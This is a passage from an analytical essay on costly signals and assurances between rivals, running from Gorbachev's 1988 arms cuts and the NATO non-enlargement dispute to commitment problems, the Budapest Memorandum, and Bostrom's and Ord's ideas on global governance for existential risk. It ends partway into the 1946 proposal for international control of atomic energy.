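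Gorbachev's own term was "reasonable sufficiency", which roughly meant having enough forces for defense and no more. He introduced it on a visit to France in 1985, according to *Mikhail Gorbachev's "New Thinking"* by the American air force captain Kenneth Knotts (1991). Soviet civilians and officers then argued for years about how much was enough.

In December 1987 three civilian analysts, Vitaly Zhurkin, Sergei Karaganov and Andrei Kortunov, proposed a strict definition of how much military power was enough. The Soviet Union should be able to deny an aggressor a quick regional victory, but it did not need to be able to win a large regional war. By this standard a country can have enough weapons even if its rival has more, so it can make cuts without waiting for a treaty.

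Many officers wanted a definition of sufficiency that would require less change. General Petr Lushev, a first deputy defense minister, suggested that the existing balance with NATO was sufficient. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, accepted lower numbers if the two sides stayed in balance. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, sounded more radical when he said that neither alliance should have the forces for an offensive. But in a 1987 book he wrote that defense alone could not smash an enemy, and that Soviet forces had to be able to launch a decisive offensive after stopping an attack.

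This was a serious problem for anyone hoping to reassure NATO, since an army that can launch a decisive counteroffensive can probably also invade. Such an army would fail Boserup's condition for mutual security even if its commanders sincerely meant to wait for the other side to attack. Jeffrey Legro found in *Soviet crisis decision-making and the Gorbachev reforms* (1989) that many officers interpreted the new doctrine this way. One article recommended that troops spend half their training on attack and half on defense. A Soviet military dictionary counted air strikes on an enemy who was still preparing to attack as a form of active defense.

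Scott found a book for Soviet officers that explained the apparent contradiction. Military doctrine had a political side and a military-technical side, and only the political side was defensive. He also pointed out that Leonid Brezhnev had called Soviet forces "fully sufficient" in 1966, near the start of a huge buildup. Western governments therefore could not learn much from the phrase and had to see which Soviet definition would win.

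### The speech of 7 December 1988

Gorbachev gave part of the answer at the United Nations in New York, where he announced the following cuts without asking for any in return:

| Where | What the Soviet Union would cut within about two years |
|---|---|
| Soviet armed forces as a whole | 500,000 troops, out of about 5.1 million |
| Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union | 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft |
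| East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary (included in the totals above) | Six tank divisions, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks |

The choice of which units to withdraw mattered as much as the size of the cuts. Gorbachev (1988), in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, promised to withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing forces and to give the remaining divisions a clearly defensive structure. Møller had suggested giving up river-crossing equipment, which an invader needs. Von Hippel thinks that Western and Soviet participants at a workshop in Moscow the year before the address had suggested a first cut of 1,000 tanks. Gorbachev also said that every nation, without exception, had the right to choose its own system.

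The Soviet general staff had fought any unilateral cut because it wanted to trade its tanks for Western concessions. In February 1988 a deputy defense minister, Ivan Tretyak, said commanders should consider any change to the army "a thousand times over". Military opposition apparently kept Gorbachev from withdrawing divisions from Hungary that summer. The Los Angeles Times' *At the Turning Point on Conventional Arms*, published two days after the speech, gives three reasons why he could finally go ahead: the economy was visibly worsening, negotiations with NATO looked likely to take years, and his main conservative rival, Yegor Ligachev, had lost influence in September.

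Even so, Gorbachev told the full Politburo, the party's top committee, about the plan without giving it the numbers. On 3 November he also explained to it why he could not yet publish the military budget. He said the country was spending more than twice as much as the United States, and if this came out, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell." He was asking other countries to trust him while hiding a fact that would have alarmed them. A government that no longer wants to threaten anyone may still want to hide the military spending it inherited.

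The speech surprised American intelligence. Two weeks earlier, an official estimate had judged that Moscow would prefer to negotiate mutual cuts and might try to pass off a reorganization of its forces as a unilateral reduction. Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, called the announcement the most significant step since the alliance began. Some allied governments worried about its effect on their voters. Italian officials complained to an American envoy that it would be hard to maintain military spending if the public stopped feeling threatened.

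That afternoon, Reagan told Gorbachev that it all sounded good to him. The president-elect, George H. W. Bush, said he would need a little time to review the issues, and the review went on for months. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought that the speech was largely rhetoric and that an early summit would only help Soviet propaganda. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev later called 1989 the lost year.

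### What the skeptics were waiting for

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988), published eight days after the speech, shows what a careful skeptic could still doubt. The Soviet army might disband construction brigades and keep its combat troops. It might scrap old tanks and keep the modern ones, or move tanks a few hundred kilometers east. The report still treated the announcement as an important admission that Soviet forces were much larger than self-defense required.

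Later events answered most of the questions that skeptics raised.

| What was still unproven | What happened |
|---|---|
| Whether the divisions would really leave | Three tank divisions had left by 1 October 1989, according to the Soviet general staff |
| Whether the cuts would reach East Germany, where the best Soviet troops were | Four of the six divisions came from there |
| Whether the Warsaw Pact would keep its lead of 2 to 1 in tanks and 2.5 to 1 in artillery | A 1990 treaty on conventional forces set equal limits, which required the Pact to give up another 13,000 tanks and NATO 4,000 |
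| Whether Soviet military spending was falling | In November 1989 the American government estimated a small drop, from 15–17% of national output to 14–16% |
| Whether all Soviet forces would go home | In early 1990 Moscow agreed to leave Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and the last Russian troops left Germany in 1994 |

Skeptics who expected some cheating were also right. Before signing the 1990 treaty, the Soviet military moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. The secret biological weapons program described earlier was still running. Gorbachev may not have controlled all of this, but a Western government that trusted every Soviet statement in 1990 would have made some serious mistakes.

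The hardest doubt to answer was whether Soviet restraint would last. Knotts describes a group of Western analysts who thought Gorbachev wanted a breathing space, in which the Soviet Union would cut its forces, borrow Western money and technology, and repair its economy before returning to the competition with better weapons. This theory could explain almost everything Gorbachev had done by the end of 1988, since a state planning to recover its strength would also sign the INF Treaty, leave Afghanistan and send home half a million soldiers it could no longer afford.

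A Soviet Union that still had aggressive aims would have had much less reason to give up Eastern Europe. In May 1989 Bush made self-determination there one of his tests of Soviet intentions. In June Solidarity, an opposition movement that had grown out of a trade union, won almost every seat it could contest in Poland's parliament, and by September a non-Communist was leading the government. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans that month. On 9 November crowds in Berlin forced open the Wall. Soviet leaders had sent tanks to crush uprisings in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 the more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks.

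Moscow gave up far more in this step than in any earlier one. The Soviet Union had gained its position in Eastern Europe through a war that killed about 27 million of its people, and it lost the whole alliance within two years. The step was also hard to reverse. Gorbachev could have returned a tank division to Hungary in a few weeks, but restoring Communist rule across the region would have meant invading several countries at once. Bush met him at Malta in December and offered economic cooperation, and in July 1990 NATO's leaders proposed a joint declaration that the two alliances were no longer adversaries.

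Gorbachev probably did not intend to lose the Soviet Union's allies. He seems to have expected that reformed socialist governments would stay allied with Moscow. But once he saw where the process was leading, he had many chances to stop it, and each time he chose not to use force. His restraint was less complete inside the Soviet Union, where troops killed 14 people in Lithuania's capital in January 1991. Knotts, who finished his study that June, still thought Soviet aims were uncertain and advised the United States to keep enough forces in case Moscow changed course.

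### Why Moscow changed

In debates about the end of the Cold War, some scholars explain why Soviet policy changed, and others explain why Western governments believed that it had. The two questions are connected because a concession made out of exhaustion is weaker evidence of a government's aims than one it could have avoided.

Economic decline is the most popular explanation for the change in policy. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union could no longer afford its rivalry with a richer and more innovative West, and that even conservatives in Moscow came to see the need to retreat. The military burden was enormous, and the Heritage Foundation cited estimates of up to 20% of the economy. Knotts also thought reviving the economy was Gorbachev's central aim.

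Decline explains why Moscow wanted to spend less, but not the form the cuts took. A government that only wants to save money can disband any half million soldiers, and has no particular reason to start with river-crossing units or to hold contested elections. Decline also doesn't easily explain the timing, since growth had been slowing since the 1970s while Soviet leaders kept arming. Brooks and Wohlforth can reply that leaders take years to recognize decline, and that once they did, Gorbachev's opponents had no affordable alternative to offer.

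American pressure is a related explanation. The Heritage Foundation gave much of the credit to Reagan's military buildup and to American support for rebels fighting Soviet-backed governments. The evidence is mixed. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks when new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in November 1983, and Moscow made its largest concessions after American military spending had peaked. But the INF Treaty would hardly have been possible if the United States had had no missiles in Europe to give up.

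Thomas Risse-Kappen and Matthew Evangelista emphasize ideas that crossed borders through networks like von Hippel's. They argue that an idea needs a powerful supporter. In the highly centralized Soviet system, outsiders struggled to get a hearing, but once Gorbachev was convinced, he could change policy quickly. The details of the UN speech are good evidence for this view. His commanders opposed the cuts, and the budget did not require cutting those particular units, but Western and Soviet advocates of non-offensive defense had been recommending something very similar.

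In *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, Richard Ned Lebow (1999) groups the explanations by whether they stress the balance of power, ideas, domestic politics or individual leaders. He thinks most of them are partial and depend on one another. For example, economic trouble made leaders look for new ideas, and those ideas needed a leader willing to act on them.

The leader seems to have mattered a great deal. In March 1985 the Politburo might have chosen Viktor Grishin, the party chief in Moscow, and Knotts writes that the decision may have depended on the support of the veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Grishin would have inherited the same economy, American pressure and reform-minded scientists. He might well have cut military spending, but it is hard to imagine him freeing Sakharov or letting the Berlin Wall fall.

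### Which step persuaded the West?

Kydd calls the INF Treaty the first important costly signal of the Soviet Union's peaceful intentions. In his account, the test moratorium and similar gestures had sacrificed too little to prove anything, but a greedy Soviet Union would have been less willing to accept the treaty's unequal cuts and intrusive inspections. The withdrawal from Afghanistan, the UN speech and the events of 1989 then finished convincing the West.

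The newer account, by Penn State's Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, puts domestic reform first. They argue that trust in the early 1980s was too low for either side to risk serious arms control, but that Gorbachev could free dissidents and loosen censorship without giving the West much to exploit. In their account, these reforms then made the treaty possible. They have good testimony from Shultz, Matlock and Thatcher, and from Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and thought glasnost and perestroika had improved relations. A senior CIA analyst later said that after the political changes of autumn 1988, nobody could dismiss the reforms as mere talk.

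But the order of events does not fully fit this account. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in intermediate-range missiles, when Sakharov was still exiled in Gorky and glasnost had barely begun. The main obstacle was missile defense, and Gorbachev removed it four months later when he stopped making a deal on these missiles conditional on limits to missile defense. The final treaty was also close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981, so the United States could accept it without trusting Moscow much more than before, especially with inspectors at the bases. The reforms probably did less to produce the agreement than to help it through the Senate and convince people that it was the start of something larger.

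Neither the treaty nor the reforms had convinced everyone by the end of 1988, as the intelligence estimate written just before the UN speech shows. There may have been no single turning point, because people started with different levels of trust. If the domestic reforms, the INF Treaty and the UN cuts were each twice as likely to come from a security seeker as from a greedy state, an official who initially thought it 20% likely that the Soviet Union was a security seeker would reach 67% after all three. One who began at 5% would reach only 30%. If letting Eastern Europe go was ten times as likely from a security seeker, the second official would then jump to 81%. Shultz roughly followed the first path and Scowcroft the second. The calculation treats the three earlier steps as separate pieces of evidence, but to someone who thought a wish for breathing space explained all of them, the three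 together were only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

Personal contact is the other common explanation for Western trust. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, in a book on the summits presented by the National Security Archive (2017), argue that the meetings taught both sides a great deal and made them feel much less threatened. The change of president in January 1989 offers a rough test. Soviet behavior had not worsened, but American policy quickly became more suspicious because people who had spent years talking to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze left office. Personal experience therefore mattered, but most of the newcomers also came to believe Gorbachev within about a year, which suggests that strong enough evidence can persuade officials who never had that experience.

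Rosato concludes in his book chapter "The End of the Cold War" that American and Soviet leaders remained uncertain whether they could trust each other between 1985 and 1990. Bush's caution supports this conclusion. Even so, the two governments cooperated on a scale that few had expected in 1985.

### How much one case can prove

Almost everything that might have ended the Cold War was present at once in the late 1980s, including a failing Soviet economy, American pressure, new ideas, an unusual Soviet leader and frequent summits. Historians therefore can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Theorists also chose the case because it ended well, so it can show that reassurance between bitter rivals is possible but not how often it works. Lebow recommends comparing it with other rivalries, such as those between Egypt and Israel or Britain and France, and including attempts at accommodation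 that failed.

In 1956 the Soviet Union announced a troop cut more than twice as large as Gorbachev's, but it did little to reassure Washington. Khrushchev allowed no inspections, and that November he sent tanks into Hungary. The size of the cut seems to have mattered less than what else the government was doing.

China's leaders were watching Gorbachev too. They had named three obstacles to better relations with Moscow: Soviet troops along their border, the war in Afghanistan, and Soviet support for Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia. Gorbachev made progress on all three, and in May 1989 he visited Beijing to restore normal relations. Glasnost did not help him with China's leaders. Student protesters in Tiananmen Square welcomed him as a reformer, and a few weeks later the government sent in the army against them. This fits the argument by McManus and her coauthors that a domestic policy reassures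 only those who share the values behind it. Domestic liberalization was therefore not necessary for trusting Gorbachev, even if it was important to Shultz and Thatcher.

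## What protects a side after it has made concessions?

By 1990 most Western governments had stopped fearing Gorbachev, partly because he had given up so much of what had frightened them. Now Moscow had to worry about their intentions. A costly signal is of limited use here, because it shows what a government wants at the time but doesn't bind anyone later. The next government may have other aims, and the same government may want more once it is stronger. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

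A concession can make a side more vulnerable by shifting power to the side that receives it. In 1876 the Kingdom of Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States, and its sugar growers came to depend on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used this dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor, as the political scientist Reid Pauly recounts in *The Art of Coercion* (2025).

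Suppose two states, X and Y, share territory worth 100. A war would cost each 10, and each has an even chance of winning everything, so war is worth 40 to either. X threatens to attack unless Y dismantles its border forts, and promises to leave Y with 45 if it does. Without the forts, Y's chance of winning would drop to 30%, and war would be worth only 20 to it. X could then break the promise and push Y down to 20. If Y thinks the promise will hold with probability *k*, the deal is worth 45*k* + 20(1 − *k*) to Y, which is at least 40 only when *k* is 0.8 or more.

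Trusting the present government may not be enough to reach that figure. If the rival will have three governments over the life of the deal, and each has an independent 90% chance of being a security seeker, there is about a 73% chance that all three will be security seekers.

### The assurance dilemma

Reassurance is a state's message that it means another state no harm, whereas an assurance is a promise not to harm the other state if it complies. Every threat meant to change a target's behavior needs an assurance, because a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in.

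Pauly introduced the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) and developed it in his book. The steps a state takes to make its threat believable often make its promise not to carry it out if the target complies less believable. A powerful state can easily carry out a threat, even after the target has complied. This may help explain why strong states are surprisingly bad at coercion. American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how scholars count.

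The target's choice comes down to a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance of punishment if it defies the threat, *q* the chance of punishment if it complies, *H* the harm from punishment and *V* the value of what it would give up. It should comply when

(*p* − *q*)*H* > *V*.

If *H* is 10, *V* is 3, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, the left side is 5, so the target complies. Suppose the threatening state masses more troops. This raises *p* to 0.9, but it also raises *q* to 0.7 because the troops look like the start of an invasion. The left side falls to 2, so the target defies the threat, even though it finds the threat more believable than before.

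Pauly gives several reasons why even a sincere state might punish a target that has complied. The state may have other complaints against the target and only one punishment for all of them. It may also lose control of its allies. In 1757 a French general agreed to let the British garrison of Fort William Henry leave safely, but his Native allies, who had come for plunder and received no other pay, attacked the departing column and caused dozens of casualties. A concession may also reveal something that makes the threatening state angrier. A government that admits to an old weapons program may convince its accusers that it is hiding more.

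States can reduce these fears. In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iranian missiles and foreign policy, so that Iran could get relief by conceding on the nuclear issue alone. Western governments already knew a lot about Iran's past weapons work, so Iran would reveal less by making a deal.

Nobody was threatening Gorbachev in this way in 1990, so Pauly's theory does not strictly cover his case, but part of it still applies. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argue that the credibility of an assurance depends on a state's power and its reputation for restraint. As the Soviet Union weakened, it had to rely increasingly on reputation for restraint.

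### What Western leaders told Moscow about NATO

By early 1990 East Germany was collapsing. West Germany wanted to absorb it and stay in NATO, while Gorbachev wanted a united Germany outside the alliance. At the end of January, the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, proposed a compromise in which Germany would stay in NATO but NATO would not move into the eastern part. The American secretary of state, James Baker, presented a version of this proposal in Moscow.

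| Date | Speaker | What Soviet leaders heard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 1990 | Baker | NATO's jurisdiction and forces would not move "one inch to the East" |
| 10 February 1990 | Helmut Kohl, West German chancellor | NATO should not expand the sphere of its activity |
| March 1991 | John Major, British prime minister | He foresaw no circumstances in which East European countries could be in NATO |
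| March 1991 | Douglas Hurd, British foreign secretary | NATO had no plans to bring in the countries of Central and Eastern Europe |
| May 1991 | François Mitterrand, French president | East European countries joining NATO would make Moscow feel isolated, and this was the wrong road for Europe |

The wording comes from Soviet records. Yevgeny Primakov, later Russia's foreign minister and prime minister, collected most of them for his memoir *Meetings at the Crossroads* (2015). The West German transcript of Kohl's remark is narrower and refers to the territory of East Germany.

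Baker's formula did not last long, because White House officials saw that NATO could hardly defend Germany if its jurisdiction covered only half the country. On the day Baker met Gorbachev, President Bush wrote to Kohl proposing a "special military status" for eastern Germany instead. In May Baker brought Moscow nine assurances, including further arms talks, a German promise not to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a larger role for the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. Robert Gates, Bush's deputy national security adviser, later wrote that "we were trying to bribe the Soviets out of Germany." Gorbachev accepted a united Germany in NATO in July.

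The September 1990 treaty on German unification gave Gorbachev some specific protections. No German units assigned to NATO could enter the former East Germany until the last Soviet troops had left in 1994, and even then no foreign troops or nuclear weapons could be stationed there. Germany also made the large payments it had agreed to separately. The treaty did not address whether NATO could later admit other countries.

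### Did the West break a promise?

Historians now mostly agree about who said what, but disagree about what the words covered and whether they count as a promise. Mark Kramer, in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009), argues that Baker and Gorbachev were talking only about East Germany. The Warsaw Pact still existed, and Polish leaders were so worried about a united Germany that they wanted Soviet troops to stay. When Gorbachev discussed Germany with ten advisers on 26 January, none mentioned that other Soviet allies might join NATO. He was trying to keep Germany out of NATO and thought he could delay unification for years.

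An American summary of Genscher's talk with Baker on 2 February is awkward for this view. It records Genscher saying that the Soviets needed to hear that NATO would not extend to East Germany "nor anywhere else in Eastern Europe". Philip Zelikow, who handled NATO on Bush's staff, responds in *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order* (Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues, 2024) that Genscher hoped a new pan-European system would soon absorb both alliances, so under his plan NATO might no longer have existed.

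Joshua Shifrinson takes the Russian complaint more seriously. In *Deal or No Deal* (2016), he argues that American officials gave informal assurances throughout 1990, not only in February, and that such assurances are a normal part of diplomacy. He accepts that there was no formal deal, but thinks enlargement violated the spirit of the talks. He also finds that Washington offered Moscow a cooperative Europe while quietly preserving its own freedom to act. Savranskaya and Blanton's *NATO Expansion* (2017) similarly describes a "cascade of assurances" to Soviet leaders. *“Breach of Promise” by the West*, published by BAKS, the German government's security policy academy, objects that their documents were already known and that only the interpretation was new.

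Marc Trachtenberg takes a middle position. According to a summary of *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990* (2021), he thinks that Russian leaders were not simply inventing a story and that the Americans did not set out to mislead anyone, but that there was an element of bad faith when policy changed months later. Julie Garey notes in *Article Review 151* (2021) that he also found little evidence that Gorbachev and his foreign minister thought at the time that the assurances covered all of Eastern Europe. Gorbachev said in 2014 that nobody had discussed NATO's expansion in 1990, but that the expansion still violated the spirit of what he was told.

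Kramer seems to be right about what Baker was offering in February 1990. The statements of 1991 are harder to dismiss, since Major and Mitterrand were plainly talking about Eastern Europe. But they were describing what they expected, and a leader can honestly say he foresees no enlargement without promising anything. Of the speakers in the table, only Kohl was still in office when NATO invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join in July 1997. Primakov regretted that Soviet leaders had not put the assurances into a treaty, and believed they could have done so in 1990. That would have been difficult, because such a treaty would have settled Poland's future without Poland's consent.

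### How enlargement looked from inside and outside

In October 1993 the Clinton administration offered all the former Communist countries, including Russia, military cooperation with NATO through the Partnership for Peace. American officials led President Yeltsin to believe that this was an alternative to enlarging NATO while they were already planning to enlarge it, according to the National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative to expanded NATO* (2018). Yeltsin found out within about a year. On 5 December 1994, at a summit in Budapest, he warned in front of Clinton that Europe was heading for a "cold peace".

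Kydd analyzed the resulting dilemma in a 2001 article. NATO's existing members could not be sure that newcomers would be good partners, and admitting them might have brought their quarrels into the alliance. NATO therefore expected applicants to settle disputes with their neighbors, put their armies under civilian control and govern democratically. These conditions worked as costly signals, because a government that wanted to keep its quarrels going would have had to give up too much to meet them. Hungary, for example, signed treaties with Slovakia and Romania confirming its borders, even though large Hungarian minorities lived in both countries.

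The same process damaged trust with Russia. Germans could learn something about Hungary from the entry conditions, but the conditions gave Russians no evidence about NATO's own motives, and a greedy alliance would also have wanted new members. Suppose a security-seeking alliance would admit willing neighbors 60% of the time and a greedy one 90% of the time. A Russian official who started with a trust of 0.5 should lower it to 0.4 after seeing NATO expand, even if NATO meant no harm.

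To limit the damage, NATO stated in a 1997 agreement with Russia that it had no intention of placing nuclear weapons in the new member countries and would not permanently station substantial combat forces there in the security environment of the time. The agreement also created a joint council where Russia could state its views but not veto NATO's decisions. The three new members joined on 12 March 1999. Twelve days later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without the approval of the UN Security Council, and after that far fewer Russian officials called the alliance purely defensive.

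Defenders of enlargement reply that Russia's neighbors had good reason to want protection. John Herbst, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, points out in the forum with Zelikow that Moscow was supporting separatists in Georgia and Moldova from the early 1990s, before anyone was seriously discussing which countries should join NATO. Russia has since invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside the alliance, but no NATO member. Herbst also thinks, however, that NATO gave too little thought to the countries it left out. In 2008 it alarmed Moscow without deterring it by declaring that Ukraine and Georgia would become members one day, but giving them no date and no protection in the meantime.

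### Learning from Gorbachev's fate

Russian leaders say they have learned not to rely on Western good will. In Munich in 2007, Putin asked what had become of the assurances given after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Ten years later he said that Russia's most serious mistake with the West was trusting it too much, and that Gorbachev should have got the promise about NATO on paper. These complaints partly serve to justify his own policies. In 2002, when his relations with Washington were better, Putin said that Ukraine's dealings with NATO were a matter for Ukraine and NATO.

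Chinese leaders mostly draw a lesson about domestic politics from the Soviet collapse. In a December 2012 speech to party officials, which later leaked, Xi Jinping blamed the collapse on a loss of faith in Communism and on the party's loss of control over the army. He said nobody was man enough to resist when the end came. Chinese officials have treated glasnost as a warning since the collapse.

The risk of losing power makes domestic reform harder to use as reassurance. Gorbachev's reforms at home impressed Western leaders who might have dismissed a missile cut, but within seven years of taking power he had lost office and the Soviet Union had dissolved. A Chinese leader who wanted to reassure Washington would have to consider whether similar reforms would end the party's rule.

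### Promises to Ukraine and Libya

Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union and agreed to send them to Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum on the day of Yeltsin's outburst, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators called these commitments assurances because a guarantee might have obliged the United States to fight. The signatories promised only to consult one another if a question arose about the commitments, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

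Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and refused to attend the consultations Ukraine asked for. So getting a promise in writing, as Primakov wished Gorbachev had done, isn't enough either. This doesn't mean Ukraine should have kept the warheads, because Moscow controlled the launch codes, and replacing them would have taken time and money while Ukraine faced sanctions from both East and West. But Ukraine could probably have held out for more than consultations.

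Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Pauly argues that the American invasion of Iraq that year made him ask for assurances rather than frightening him into giving in at once. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011, when Qaddafi's forces threatened to crush an uprising, NATO bombed them with the Security Council's authorization. Rebels killed Qaddafi that October.

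Western governments could say that they had attacked over a different issue, which is again the problem of multiple complaints. Libya had also been far from building a bomb in 2003, with much of its equipment still in crates. But since the attack, North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its weapons. Iran drew a less absolute conclusion. As Pauly points out in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025), it signed the nuclear agreement four years after Qaddafi's death. After President Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, Iran became much more reluctant to make another.

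### What can bind a stronger party?

The simplest protection is to exchange concessions in stages. A state that divides a concession worth 100 into ten equal parts risks losing only 10 at a time. The settlement on Germany worked partly because Soviet troops left over four years, during which Germany was paying and NATO-assigned units had to stay out of the east, so Moscow always had something left to withhold. However, slow exchanges give both sides more time to change governments or fall behind on their commitments. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for two power reactors. Construction ran years late, North Korea cheated, and neither side got what it wanted. Staging also stops protecting the weaker side once the last part has changed hands.

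A state can instead keep its concessions reversible. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran stored thousands of centrifuges and kept its scientists, so it could expand its program again after the United States withdrew. This gave the United States a reason to regret leaving. But an adversary that fears a return to weapons work may prefer to destroy the means of returning, so reversibility protects the weaker side only if it can survive long enough to reverse its concessions. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites days before a planned round of talks, and the United States also bombed them that month.

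An outside guarantor can help if both sides trust it and neither can overrule it. The political scientist Barbara Walter found that third parties can end civil wars by guaranteeing each side's security. Great powers have no authority above them to do this, and a small guarantor may give in to pressure. In September 2023, Iran released five American prisoners, and $6 billion of its frozen oil money moved from South Korea to Qatar, which was to supervise how it was spent. The next month, after Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had received any of it. A guarantor strong enough to resist that pressure would have been harder to find and would probably have wanted something in return.

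The political scientist John Ikenberry proposed a broader remedy in his 2001 book *After Victory*. A state that has just won a great war can place itself under common institutions, which give weaker states a say in its decisions and make its power less frightening. In return, they accept its leadership instead of constantly resisting it. The strong state gives up some freedom of action now for an order that may outlast its superiority. Ikenberry's best example is the American alliance system after 1945. Baker made a similar argument to Gorbachev when he said that NATO would restrain a united Germany.

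Institutions protect their members much better than outsiders. Germany's neighbors sat on NATO's councils and could object there to what Germany did, while Russia could only object from outside. Its Security Council veto did not stop NATO from bombing Yugoslavia. Full NATO membership for Russia might have bound both sides, but it would also have given Russia a veto over the defense of Poland.

When other protections fail, a weaker state can still rely on its ability to hurt a stronger state that breaks its promise. If the stronger state would gain 10 by breaking the promise and lose 15 if the weaker state retaliated, a two-thirds chance of retaliation is enough to remove the temptation. Russia lost allies and influence after 1991, but it kept thousands of nuclear warheads, so no Western government could seriously consider invading it, regardless of what anyone had told Gorbachev.

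The threat does not have to be that extreme. In the model by Schram and Yoder, a rising state knows how far its aims conflict with those of a declining state, but the declining state does not. The rising state decides how much to demand, which also determines how much power it gains. The declining state can respond by doing nothing, starting a war, or taking limited measures that reduce the shift in power. When limited measures are available, the declining state does not need to risk a preventive war, and a rising state with compatible aims can show this by limiting its demands. The declining state can even do better when its rival can gain power at some cost than when it cannot.

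This protection burdens both sides, since limited measures do real damage and the stronger state has to live beside a neighbor that can harm it. The weaker side also has to keep the means to take such measures while it still can. In March 2014 Ukraine's acting defense minister reported that only about 6,000 of its soldiers were ready for combat. A larger army, built for defense, would have frightened Moscow far less than 1,900 nuclear warheads and might have protected Crimea better than the Budapest Memorandum did.

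## Can a project to protect civilization be designed so that rivals can join it?

A government that joins a project to protect civilization may have to open its laboratories before it knows how the project will use its power. Whether it takes that risk depends on both the project's goals and its design.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposed one such goal, existential security, which he defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. It has to stay low because even a risk of 0.1% a year would leave humanity a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000. Ord wants humanity to reach existential security before deciding what to do with its future. His definition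 does not specify which institutions would keep the risk low, but they would probably have to last a very long time.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom does not claim that a black ball exists, but he thinks that if one does, the world would need two things it now lacks: preventive policing that lets states stop almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance that stops states from using such a technology themselves or racing to get it.

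To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings, and an officer can send police or a drone if something looks suspicious. He says there are weighty arguments for and against building such a system, and he doesn't judge which side is stronger.

### What a rival would fear

Surveillance is the most obvious worry. Inspectors looking for a secret pathogen laboratory may also find missile factories, or learn that a country is weaker than it pretends. A rival could also worry about how other governments monitor their own people. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations, so better domestic control may make conflict between states worse.

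Enforcement is another obstacle to rivals joining. In Bostrom's scenario of an easily made plague, a country that refused to monitor its citizens closely, even out of concern for their privacy, would endanger everyone, much like a failed state that shelters pirates. Other countries would have grounds to complain, and a global institution could compel it to act. Bostrom also suggests that such an institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a state cheated. A government that expected to be outvoted would have trouble telling this institution from a hostile alliance.

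The project might also control a decisive technology. Bostrom notes that, under his hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. Every other great power would have a reason to stop that superpower's rise, including those that agreed with it about the danger.

These fears are worse if members cannot leave. Suppose that, compared with staying out, a state gains 1 by joining an honest project and loses 9 by joining one that turns against it. It should join only if it thinks the project is at least 90% likely to be honest. If it could leave after suffering a tenth of the harm, a 47% chance would be enough. But members could also use an exit to cheat. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

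### The offer of 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed giving the technology to an international authority. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study this period for lessons about later technologies. The bomb had made such an impression that governments seriously considered ideas they would normally have dismissed as naive.

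Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, headed the committee that prepared the American position. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, did most of the work. Its leading thinker was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The board did not believe that inspection alone could enforce a ban on bombs. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of the people running them.

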